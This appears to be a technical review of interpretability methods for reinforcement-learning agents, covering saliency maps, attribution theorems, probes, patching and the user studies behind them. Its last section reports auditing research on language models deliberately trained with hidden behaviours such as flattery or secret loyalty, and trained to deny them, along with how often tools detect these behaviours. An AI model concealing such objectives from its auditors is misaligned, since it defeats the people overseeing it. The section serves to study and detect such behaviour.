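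An agent that hasn't overfitted could produce the same map. A ball in flight is predictable whoever hit it. The network could store the ball's position and direction early in the flight and calculate where it will arrive, which would be useful against any opponent. The agent's own paddle may be harder to predict if the agent samples its actions, because its movement is then partly random. A single-frame map would then mark the paddle and not the ball, as it did here.

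The ball and the opponent's paddle may also give the agent redundant information. The paddle follows the ball, so blurring either one alone might change little. It seems less likely that the blur was too weak to hide the ball, since blurring the ball the same way did produce saliency after the kill shot. But by then the agent could no longer affect the point, so that saliency may reflect the critic's prediction and not the actor's choice.

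The competing explanations predict different results if the experimenter changes more than one frame:

| Test | Memorised series of actions | Ball tracked through memory | Height read from either the ball or the opponent's paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the ball from the opponent's hit until it arrives | Agent returns the ball | Agent misses | Agent returns the ball |
| Hide the ball and the opponent's paddle for the same period | Agent returns the ball | Agent misses | Agent misses |
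| Change the ball's direction in mid-flight | Paddle goes to the old place | Paddle goes to the new place | Paddle goes to the new place |

Changing the ball's direction is the best first test because every frame still looks like ordinary Pong. If the agent tracks the ball through memory, saliency on the ball should jump just after the change, when the stored direction no longer matches the screen. To test for overfitting to the opponent, the experimenter could replace the opponent with one that moves by different rules and count how many balls the agent still returns. An agent could combine these strategies, so the share of balls returned over many trials is more informative than a single trial.

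### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even a map with none of these faults may not contain the answer to the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who sees a feature's score at an input *x* and wants to know how changing that feature by up to δ would affect the model's output, for example whether the output would rise or fall.

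Their main theorem concerns scores with two properties:

- Complete scores add up to the difference between the model's output at *x* and its average output over a set of baseline inputs, such as the training data or a black image.
- Linear scores treat features separately when the model does. If the output is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

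SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around *x* and some of the baseline lies outside the range the user asks about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near *x* with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet the second assumption.

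Suppose the user has a rule for choosing between two hypotheses about the model on the basis of the scores. Its specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when that is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. Under these assumptions, every rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

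A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, does as well as this allows.

For example, suppose two models each take one input, with a current value of 0 and a baseline value of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both. But at the current value, Model 1's output is rising as the input increases, while Model 2's has already peaked above 1 and is falling. You therefore can't tell from the score whether a small increase in the input raises or lowers the output.

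The theorem doesn't establish that trained networks usually behave like this pair, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. They tested whether the scores revealed the direction of a feature's effect and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. The image features were single pixels, so the result may not apply to whole objects in a game.

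The theorem doesn't cover many of the methods that researchers use on agents. In the example with two cues, the drops from hiding each cue add up to 0, although hiding both changes the output by 1, so these scores aren't complete. But a method outside the theorem can still fail on the same question. If hiding the input means setting it to −1, the Q-drop is also 1 for both models above. It correctly measures the effect of setting the input to its baseline value, but not the effect of a small change. The same caution applies to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models. The paper proves that its scores are neither complete nor linear, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing in the method. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these scores, but that doesn't show they are reliable.

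SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, but the theorem shows that these properties don't make it reliable for this task. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that this implies little about larger changes. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could have produced the prediction, measured by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function with bounded output, a gradient is not informative, because a function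 can have any slope at one point and do almost anything elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if the function's slope and curvature are known to be small, or if the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Their proofs concern tabular data. For an agent, the natural equivalent of checking a region is to repeat the map with the ball a few pixels higher, lower and to each side.

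The theorems also leave room for running the model many times, which is what an intervention does. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries *n* random values of a feature within a range δ and looks for a change in the output. Suppose the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the feature. The test then never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a change of at least ε is

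$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so ten pixels need roughly 20,000 trials for a sensitivity above 90%. This is a practical reason to change the game's state instead of its pixels, since the ball's height is one number in the game, however many pixels it affects.

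### Symptoms, causes and next tests

More than one cause can be present, so it is worth repeating the original comparison after each repair.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the object changes the value estimate but not the action probabilities | The map explains value | Map the probability or advantage of the chosen action |
| The score changes with the colour or blur, or patches on empty areas also have an effect | The altered image is unfamiliar | Remove the object from the game's state |
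| Hiding either of two objects changes nothing, but hiding both does | The objects carry the same information | Make the two objects conflict |
| Hiding the object for one frame changes nothing, but hiding it for many frames does | The agent uses its memory | Exchange memories between two similar screens |
| The average map is faint, but the return collapses without the object | Rare changes are costly | Find the frames where the action changes and measure the cost of each change |
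| The map is bright and the action often changes, but the return stays the same | Frequent changes are harmless, or return is too coarse | Measure the cost of each change, then compare paths and choices of action |
| Removing the object has the expected effect, but the agent doesn't follow the story in a new situation | The story goes beyond the map | Write down a rival story and test a case where the two differ |

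## Which other tools to add, and what each can and cannot show

A saliency map doesn't show how the agent plays over a whole episode, or what the network computes between receiving the screen and choosing an action. Tools that show behaviour need only the agent and its game, but tools for inspecting the network need access to its activations, the numbers its units pass to one another.

### Tools that show behaviour

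Watching every episode would take too long, so a policy summary selects short clips in which the choice of action matters most. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, scores each state by the gap between the best and the worst action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If going left has a Q-value of 30 and going right has 10, the state scores 20 and its clip is likely to appear in the summary. If the values are 30 and 29, the score is only 1. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) classifies summaries as suitable for any audience and saliency maps as tools for developers and experts. But the selection relies on the network's own estimates. An agent that doesn't recognise a danger may give all its actions nearly the same value there, and the summary will omit the clip a viewer most needs to see. Viewers also can't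 tell from selected clips how often the agent behaves in a particular way.

Reward decomposition shows which kind of reward makes the agent prefer one action to another, and Saulières places it among the explanations of single actions. The designer divides the reward into components and gives the network a separate output for each. These outputs add up to the Q-value, so the preference for action *a* over action *b* divides in the same way:

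$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \sum_c \left[Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b)\right]$$

Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man agent predicts 12 points from pellets and −2 from ghosts if it goes left, and 15 and −9 if it goes right. Its total for left is 4 points higher, with pellets contributing −3 to the difference and ghosts +7. These predictions may be wrong. Each component also stands for a source of reward, which is easy to mistake for an object on the screen. If the rewards include no penalty when a ghost catches the player, as with the agents of Greydanus's group, a ghost matters only because it stops the agent from collecting more pellets, so its whole effect appears under "pellets".

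Some researchers train a second network to produce counterfactual states, which are altered scenes in which the agent would have acted differently. The most common error is to produce a scene that the game could never reach. Gajcin and Dusparic warn that unrealistic changes waste users' time and erode their trust. They also argue that the definition of a counterfactual used for classifiers doesn't apply directly to agents, because an agent's choices depend on its goals and plans as well as its current input.

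*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) avoids impossible scenes by reaching unfamiliar situations through ordinary moves. The program lets the agent play, interrupts it at a random moment and runs an exploration policy for a fixed number of steps. It then returns control to the agent and records what happens. In the paper's example, an agent that always starts in the top-left room of a grid may never enter the top-right room during training, in which case no clip from training could show how it behaves there.

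On one of two tasks, people who saw these trajectories did better than people who saw ordinary clips. The team wrote the exploration policy by hand, which was possible only because the grid was simple. The method can't show situations that the training environment rules out, and it probably helps little if the rules of movement change everywhere.

A search for failures runs the agent in many situations and picks out those where something went wrong. A good agent rarely fails, so it helps to look for moments when its expectations were wrong as well. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this with generalised advantage estimation, a quantity that many training methods already compute:

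$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t) \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

Here *v* is the network's value estimate, δ is the error that the next step reveals in that estimate, and λ (0.95 in this study) sets the weight given to later errors. If the estimate jumps from 95% to 98% for one frame and then falls back, *Â* at that frame is about −0.03, and the program can flag that frame. The search misses mistakes that don't affect the value estimate. Even if 1,000 independent runs all succeed, the true failure rate could be about 0.3%.

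### Tools that look inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the work back to the 1980s and earlier, before the term existed. One open problem it lists is transfer to networks other than transformers, the design behind today's language models. Most game-playing agents in the saliency literature use convolutional networks. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each a grid of activations that the network computes by applying the same filter at every position.

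A linear probe tests whether a simple classifier can read a piece of information from the activations. The experimenter freezes the trained agent, records its activations during play and labels each moment with the information in question, such as the direction of the ball. The probe then learns a vector *wₖ* for each label *k* and predicts the label with the highest score:

$$\ell_k = w_k^\top g$$

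where *g* is the vector of activations. The experimenter may credit the network with something that the probe worked out for itself. Probes with few parameters reduce this risk. So does a comparison with probes trained on the raw screen, or on a network with random weights.

Feature visualisation shows what a channel responds to. One version starts from random noise and adjusts the image until the channel responds strongly, but the result may look like nothing in the game. Another collects the frames from real play that produce the strongest response. These are easier to recognise, but when objects often appear together, the viewer may mistake which one the channel responds to.

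Ablation, or removing units, tests whether the agent needs them. The experimenter usually sets their activations to zero and measures how much worse the agent plays. Zero may be an unusual value for a unit, so the change itself can make the agent play worse, much as a grey patch on the screen can. Removing a unit the agent uses can also have no effect if another unit carries the same information.

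How often an agent uses something is a poor guide to how much its performance depends on it. *Prism* (2026) describes board-game agents whose networks assign each position to a learned concept before choosing a move. Removing the most common concept, which covered 33.0% of positions, lowered the win rate by 9.4 points, while removing one that covered 15.4% lowered it by 48.2 points.

Activation patching tests what information a set of units contributes. The experimenter runs the network on two situations that differ in one respect, such as the position of the goal, and copies the units' activations from the first run into the second. If the agent then acts as it would in the first situation, those units carry the information about that difference. The copied values occur in play, but they may never occur together with the activations in the rest of the network.

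Steering means adding a vector to the agent's activations and recording how its play changes. The vector often comes from a probe or from the difference in activations between two runs. If steering works, the vector can control the behaviour, but the agent may normally produce that behaviour in some other way. A large vector can also change behaviour by disrupting the network, so experimenters need to compare it with random vectors of the same size.

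### Information that is present and information that is used

Suppose two units in a Pong agent both equal the ball's height, but the paddle's movement depends only on unit 1. A probe predicts the ball's height perfectly from either unit because it measures only how the activations relate to the ball. The experimenter can test whether each unit affects the action by intervening on it. Changing unit 1 sends the paddle to the wrong place, while making the same change to unit 2 leaves the paddle's movement unaffected.

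*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes this distinction using Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the position of the pieces from its activations, but the same kind of probe failed on a network with random weights, which is good evidence that training had put the information there. Other researchers then changed the activations to represent a different board, and the predicted moves shifted towards legal moves on that board. Only this second experiment supports the claim that the network uses its record of the board.

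An intervention on an agent should also continue over many steps. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when agents play against each other, an experimenter who changes one output and stops there can miss the effect on the rest of the game.

In Prism, replacing the assigned concept with another changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. The reported p-value of 8.6 × 10⁻⁸⁶ seems to come from a test against a 50% rate of change. But these agents always take their highest-scoring move, so the move would never change if concepts had no effect, which makes the 69.4% more informative than the p-value.

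### CoinRun: naming a feature and then removing it

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent must dodge enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the agent's predicted chance of finishing the level. In the network Hilton and colleagues studied, the value and the policy share every layer except the last.

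The team computed integrated gradients for the value estimate at the third of five convolutional layers instead of at the pixels. They combined the layer's 32 channels into a few features and named each after the frames in which it was strongest. This suggested that the network detects buzzsaws, coins and enemies separately.

The features may also explain two errors found in the search. In one, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. In the other, it fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching grey-blue agent activated the buzzsaw feature. Each error lasted one frame and did not affect the agent's play.

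To test the features, the team edited the weights. If *v* is a feature's direction among the layer's activations, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes that direction from any vector of activations. The team built *P* into the weights of the next layer, which blinded the agent to the feature. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed.

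| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made fatal collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the other failure rates almost unchanged. The team had found the feature through the value estimate, so this experiment also showed that the agent's actions depend on it. The second edit was less precise, since failures from enemies moving right rose from 0.12% to 0.97%. The team notes that enemies can change direction, which may explain the increase.

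The last row of the table shows that the agent doesn't detect buzzsaws through this feature alone. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.83 points, while removing the feature raised it by 12.39, or 39% as much. Repeating the edit never brought that share above about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The team didn't identify the agent's other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

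Some of the attribution scores also had unexpected signs. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive score at one position and a negative score next to it. The team's best guess is that the network was using redundant information. If a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of each level, and the end should add 2% to the value estimate, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall.

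Feature visualisation had mixed results. Images made from noise were featureless clouds of colour in every layer but the first. Frames from play were more useful and showed that the "coin" feature also responded to a white square in the corner of the screen that indicates the agent is moving right at full speed.

More of the features were interpretable when the agent had trained on many levels. Agents that trained on 100 levels finished 62% to 64% of new ones, and two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of their features interpretable. Agents that trained on 100,000 levels finished 99% of new ones, and 70% to 96% of their features were judged interpretable. These judgements are rough, as the width of the 4% to 53% range shows, and the team calls its explanation highly unproven. If the explanation is right, hidden features will be harder to label in most Atari agents, which play the same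 layout every time.

### The maze: finding the cheese channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

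The team began with behavioural statistics from 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner forked. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so a rule that always predicts "cheese" is right that often. A regression was right 82.4% of the time. It used the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line.

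The straight-line distance is surprising, because an agent that takes the best route would need only the number of steps. But leaving out either of the distances from the fork lowers the accuracy by less than one point, so the regression can't firmly separate their effects. The regression suggests that the choice depends on the layout of the maze, but it doesn't show how the network makes that choice.

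About halfway through the network, the team found 11 of 128 channels that were active at the cheese's position. They tested these channels with activation patching in 200 mazes. Copying the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The second figure is a control that measures how much the copying disturbs the agent when the information about the cheese stays the same.

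The team also measured the average change in action probabilities over all the squares of 30 mazes:

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increases the effect only for the cheese channels, which supports the team's label for them. But 70% of their effect remains when the cheese stays in the same place, so they seem to also carry other information. The team describes the result as somewhat weaker than expected. The average may hide large changes at a few important squares.

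Next, the team tried to redirect the agent by setting a single activation in one cheese channel to +5.5, out of 32,768 activations in the layer. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze. To measure this for a target *t* steps away, they used the probabilities of the actions along the shortest path:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Bigr)^{1/t}$$

The average over all target squares in 13 × 13 mazes was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.647, the agent has a 1.3% chance of following a ten-step path without any other move, though it can still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also detect cheese outside these 11 channels.

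To steer the agent, the team calculated a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese in the maze minus those without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting that vector didn't keep it away. Since each vector worked in only one direction, the network may not have a single adjustable value for how strongly the cheese attracts the agent.

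The team suspects that subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese from the rest of the network. Subtracting it had the same effect as deleting the cheese in two example mazes, but not in a third. The team hasn't explained how the network weighs the cheese against the corner, and its internal experiments cover only one of 15 networks trained this way. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* applies the approach to a smaller network that plays Heist, a game in which the agent collects keys in a fixed order. It names replication in other environments and architectures as the most important next step.

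### Sokoban: reading a plan and changing it

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent whose recurrent network runs three rounds of computation before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game, yet agents of this type solve more puzzles when they have extra time to compute before they start. This suggests planning, but learned rules of thumb might also benefit from more computation. Bush's group decided against saliency maps because Atrey's experiments had shown that the maps can depend on subjective interpretation.

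The group trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe read the 32 activations at one square and had only 160 parameters.

These probes did far better than probes that read the board directly. Taken together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the group made the agent wait five steps, the predictions improved as the network ran more rounds. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

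To test whether the agent used these routes, the group built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. It added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the longer one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the longer route.

| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
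|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random control vectors, which were of similar size, redirected the agent in about 30% of puzzles in most conditions, and the rate varied greatly between vectors. For the box's route, the 56.2% in layer 1 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, while the gap of more than 76 points in layer 3 is hard to explain by general disruption. Each set of 200 puzzles consists of 25 designs in eight orientations, so the puzzles are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

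In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan of another network of the same design without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 represent future moves directly. For example, high activation at a square in one channel means that a box there will move right. The team erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let them respond to a recent observation. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

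Taufeeque and colleagues then compared two ways of making the agent take a different action. For box movements, editing the channels succeeded in 86.3% of trials and using probe vectors succeeded in 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one, because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. This conclusion fits the results for the agent's movements, but it is too strong for the boxes, where the probe vectors did almost as well as editing the channels.

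Their analysis of the weights confirmed Bush's impression that the agent searches from both ends. Some filters extend a route forwards from a box, others extend one backwards from a target, and negative values at obstacles spread back along a route and erase it. The agent had trained on 10 × 10 boards, but strengthening these filters by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 puzzle. The team found similar filters in four more networks, but couldn't interpret 21 of the channels. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

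### In what order to use them

1. Run the agent in many varied situations, including some that it rarely meets in training, and record what it does. This is cheap and supplies the baseline that later tests need, like the 71.4% in the maze. Summaries and a search for failures then reduce the recordings to a number of clips that a person can watch.

2. Use saliency maps, reward decomposition and feature visualisation on those clips to form rival hypotheses.

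3. If the hypotheses concern something on the screen, change the game's state first. This is usually easier than editing the network, and the results are easier to interpret.

4. If they concern something hidden, such as a memory or a plan, train a linear probe and compare it with probes on the raw screen and on a random network. A probe that fails doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the network may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

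5. Use interventions to decide between the hypotheses. Activation patching is a good first choice because it uses values that occur in play. Include a control, such as copying from a situation where the relevant fact is the same, or adding a random vector of equal size. Let the agent play on afterwards and measure the behaviour that the hypothesis names.

6. Compare the effect with that of removing or moving the object itself, as in the CoinRun and maze studies, to find out how much of the mechanism is still missing. It is also worth predicting the result of an intervention before carrying it out. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a network learns from interventions on itself, and its score depends on how well it predicts interventions that it has not yet tried. A researcher's account of an agent can face the same test.

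## How to find out whether several tools together do better than one

Tools that answer different questions don't necessarily help more when someone uses them together. A person with two tools has more to read, and may get everything useful from one of them. Testing this takes four groups of people: one with neither tool, one with each tool alone, and one with both. If *m* is a group's average score, tool A adds

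$$m_{AB} - m_B$$

for someone who already has tool B. The combination is worth having if *m*<sub>AB</sub> is higher than both *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub>. Comparing the group that has both tools with the group that has neither can't show this, because

$$m_{AB} - m_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(m_{AB} - m_B) + (m_A - m_0)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(m_{AB} - m_A) + (m_B - m_0)\bigr]$$

Half the first bracket is the average effect of tool A, and half the second is the average effect of tool B. Their sum can be large even if only one tool has any effect.

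### Policy summaries with saliency maps

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) used this design with 133 online participants and three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent was trained on the ordinary game score, one only on eating power pills, and one on the game score with a penalty for being caught by a ghost. Participants watched five short clips of each agent. Half the participants saw clips chosen at random from recorded play, and the other half saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that leaves out clips too similar to those already chosen. Half of each group also saw LRP saliency maps laid over the clips in green.

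In one task, participants chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and the team scored their choices against an answer key. In the other, participants picked the better player from each pair of agents.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
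| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of clips. Well-chosen clips significantly raised the score for objects with and without maps, and without maps they also helped people pick the better agent (p = 0.014). Adding maps to these clips barely changed the results of either task.

With random clips, the maps may even have lowered the score for objects, which fell by half. The team tested only for an improvement and got p = 0.965. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.07.

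Two other results favour the maps, though neither is significant. With random clips, more people picked the better agent when they had maps (p = 0.062). With well-chosen clips, people who had maps wrote better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088), mainly because more of them noticed that the agents responded to the area around Pac-Man. But the team ran nine tests of the maps' effect, and about one of the nine would be expected to fall below 0.1 by chance if the maps had no effect.

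Viewing times and pauses were similar in all four groups, so the maps added little effort. This may be because people mostly ignored them. Participants mentioned the green highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their choice of objects, and in even fewer when they compared agents. In pilot studies, some people thought widely spread saliency meant the agent was careful, when it meant the agent hadn't yet learned what mattered.

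These results apply to raw maps on moving video, shown mostly to people without training in AI. The team's own checks also showed that the maps hardly depended on which action they were meant to explain. The team scored answers against what each agent was trained to do, so a faithful map could lead a participant to an answer marked wrong. For example, an agent rewarded for eating power pills might not respond to the pills on the screen as a person would.

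### Saliency maps with reward decomposition

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people with no training in AI. The agent played a simple strategy game, built for the study, in which a tank has to attack one of four objects at each step. Participants predicted the agent's choice at 14 decisions. After each prediction they saw what the agent did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The bars showed the agent's predicted reward of each type, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers gave 100% to descriptions that covered four basic concepts.

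People with both tools scored significantly higher than people with neither (p = 0.005), by about 23 points judging from the published figures. The paper concludes that it took both tools to achieve a significant improvement over no explanation, but this doesn't show that each tool needs the other. Averaged over the groups with and without the other tool, reward bars raised the score by about 0.46 standard deviations (p = 0.012) and saliency maps by about 0.31 (p = 0.086). The paper doesn't compare people who had both tools with people who had only the bars, so it doesn't show whether maps add anything to bars. With about 31 people per group, that comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of around 22 points.

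The marking scheme may also have favoured people who saw the bars. One of the four concepts was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the bars show predicted scores. Of the 46 people who mentioned this concept, 36 had seen the bars.

The bars revealed a real fault in the agent, which often predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. The evidence that saliency maps added anything is weaker. Fifteen people noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to dying, and ten of them had seen maps. If maps made no difference, ten or more of the fifteen would still have seen them about 15% of the time.

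People with both tools ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined. The extra time they needed exceeded the extra time for maps and for bars added together. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a fuller report of the same experiment, gives a likely reason. People with both tools could look at up to four rows of saliency maps, while those with only maps had one row. The group with both tools therefore had more than the other two groups' tools combined, which makes it an imperfect test of the combination. The report also found that people who saw reward bars rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps (p = 0.007).

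Having both tools did not consistently help people predict the agent's next move. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both tools were the least accurate group and people with no explanation were the most accurate. One person with no explanation correctly predicted an attack on the weakest enemy, while some of those with both tools tried to take account of everything they had seen. At another decision, everyone who had only reward bars was wrong. Some people with both tools got it right by also considering the tank's own health, but the both-tools group as a whole still did no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

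### Policy summaries with reward decomposition

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with reward bars, which they expected to be easier to interpret. They ran one study with agents driving on a simulated motorway (127 participants after screening) and another with Ms. Pac-Man agents (159 participants). For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and changing lanes, participants said which one the agent preferred or that it was indifferent.

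This time the reward bars improved the answers significantly in both studies, whether or not HIGHLIGHTS had chosen the scenes. HIGHLIGHTS alone helped in the Ms. Pac-Man study (p = 0.002) but not in the motorway study. People who had both did not do significantly better overall than people who had reward bars with randomly chosen scenes.

Septon's group suggests that the combination helps when an agent's preferences are close. It gives two examples, with the share of correct answers in each group:

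| Preference to identify | Random scenes | HIGHLIGHTS | Random scenes and bars | HIGHLIGHTS and bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving fast over changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Eating blue ghosts over eating pellets | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

The motorway example fits the suggestion, though the 95% confidence intervals for the last two columns overlap. The Ms. Pac-Man example doesn't fit it well, because adding bars to HIGHLIGHTS raised the share by only one point. With three possible answers, guessing would also be right about 33% of the time, so even the best group did no better than chance.

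Participants who were given the bars saw one still image from each scene, while the others saw short videos, because bars are hard to read on a moving picture. The experiment therefore compares videos with annotated stills, and the combination might have done better if people could have watched the clip first. The group acknowledges that the task also suited the bars, because participants had to judge which reward the agent preferred and the bars show predicted rewards.

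The study didn't measure mental effort. People with bars gave clearly better answers, but confidence and satisfaction were much the same in all groups on the motorway, and in Ms. Pac-Man they were only slightly lower for random scenes without bars. Users' opinions are therefore a poor way to decide whether to add a tool.

### Searching for planted faults

In these user studies, the experimenters had to work out what a good description of the agent would contain. A planted fault gives a firmer standard, because the experimenters know what the fault is. Marks and colleagues (2025) had teams with different kinds of access search a language model for a hidden objective. A test on one model can't show how well a tool works in general, so later researchers have built larger collections of such models.

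Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

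The investigator was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Each set-up had 896 attempts, 16 per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
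| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts written by the investigator | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer. These tools did not help the investigator until another language model wrote varied prompts and returned all the answers together.

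Five of the tools used the models' internal activations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models trained on demonstrations with the same training against confessing, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that a person can interpret, gave little benefit on any kind of model.

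The results of the best tool, text completion with generated prompts, also depended on how the group had planted the behaviour. It found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two sets of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have found only about 31% in the models trained on demonstrations. Testing it only on models trained on documents would have made it look far better than it is.

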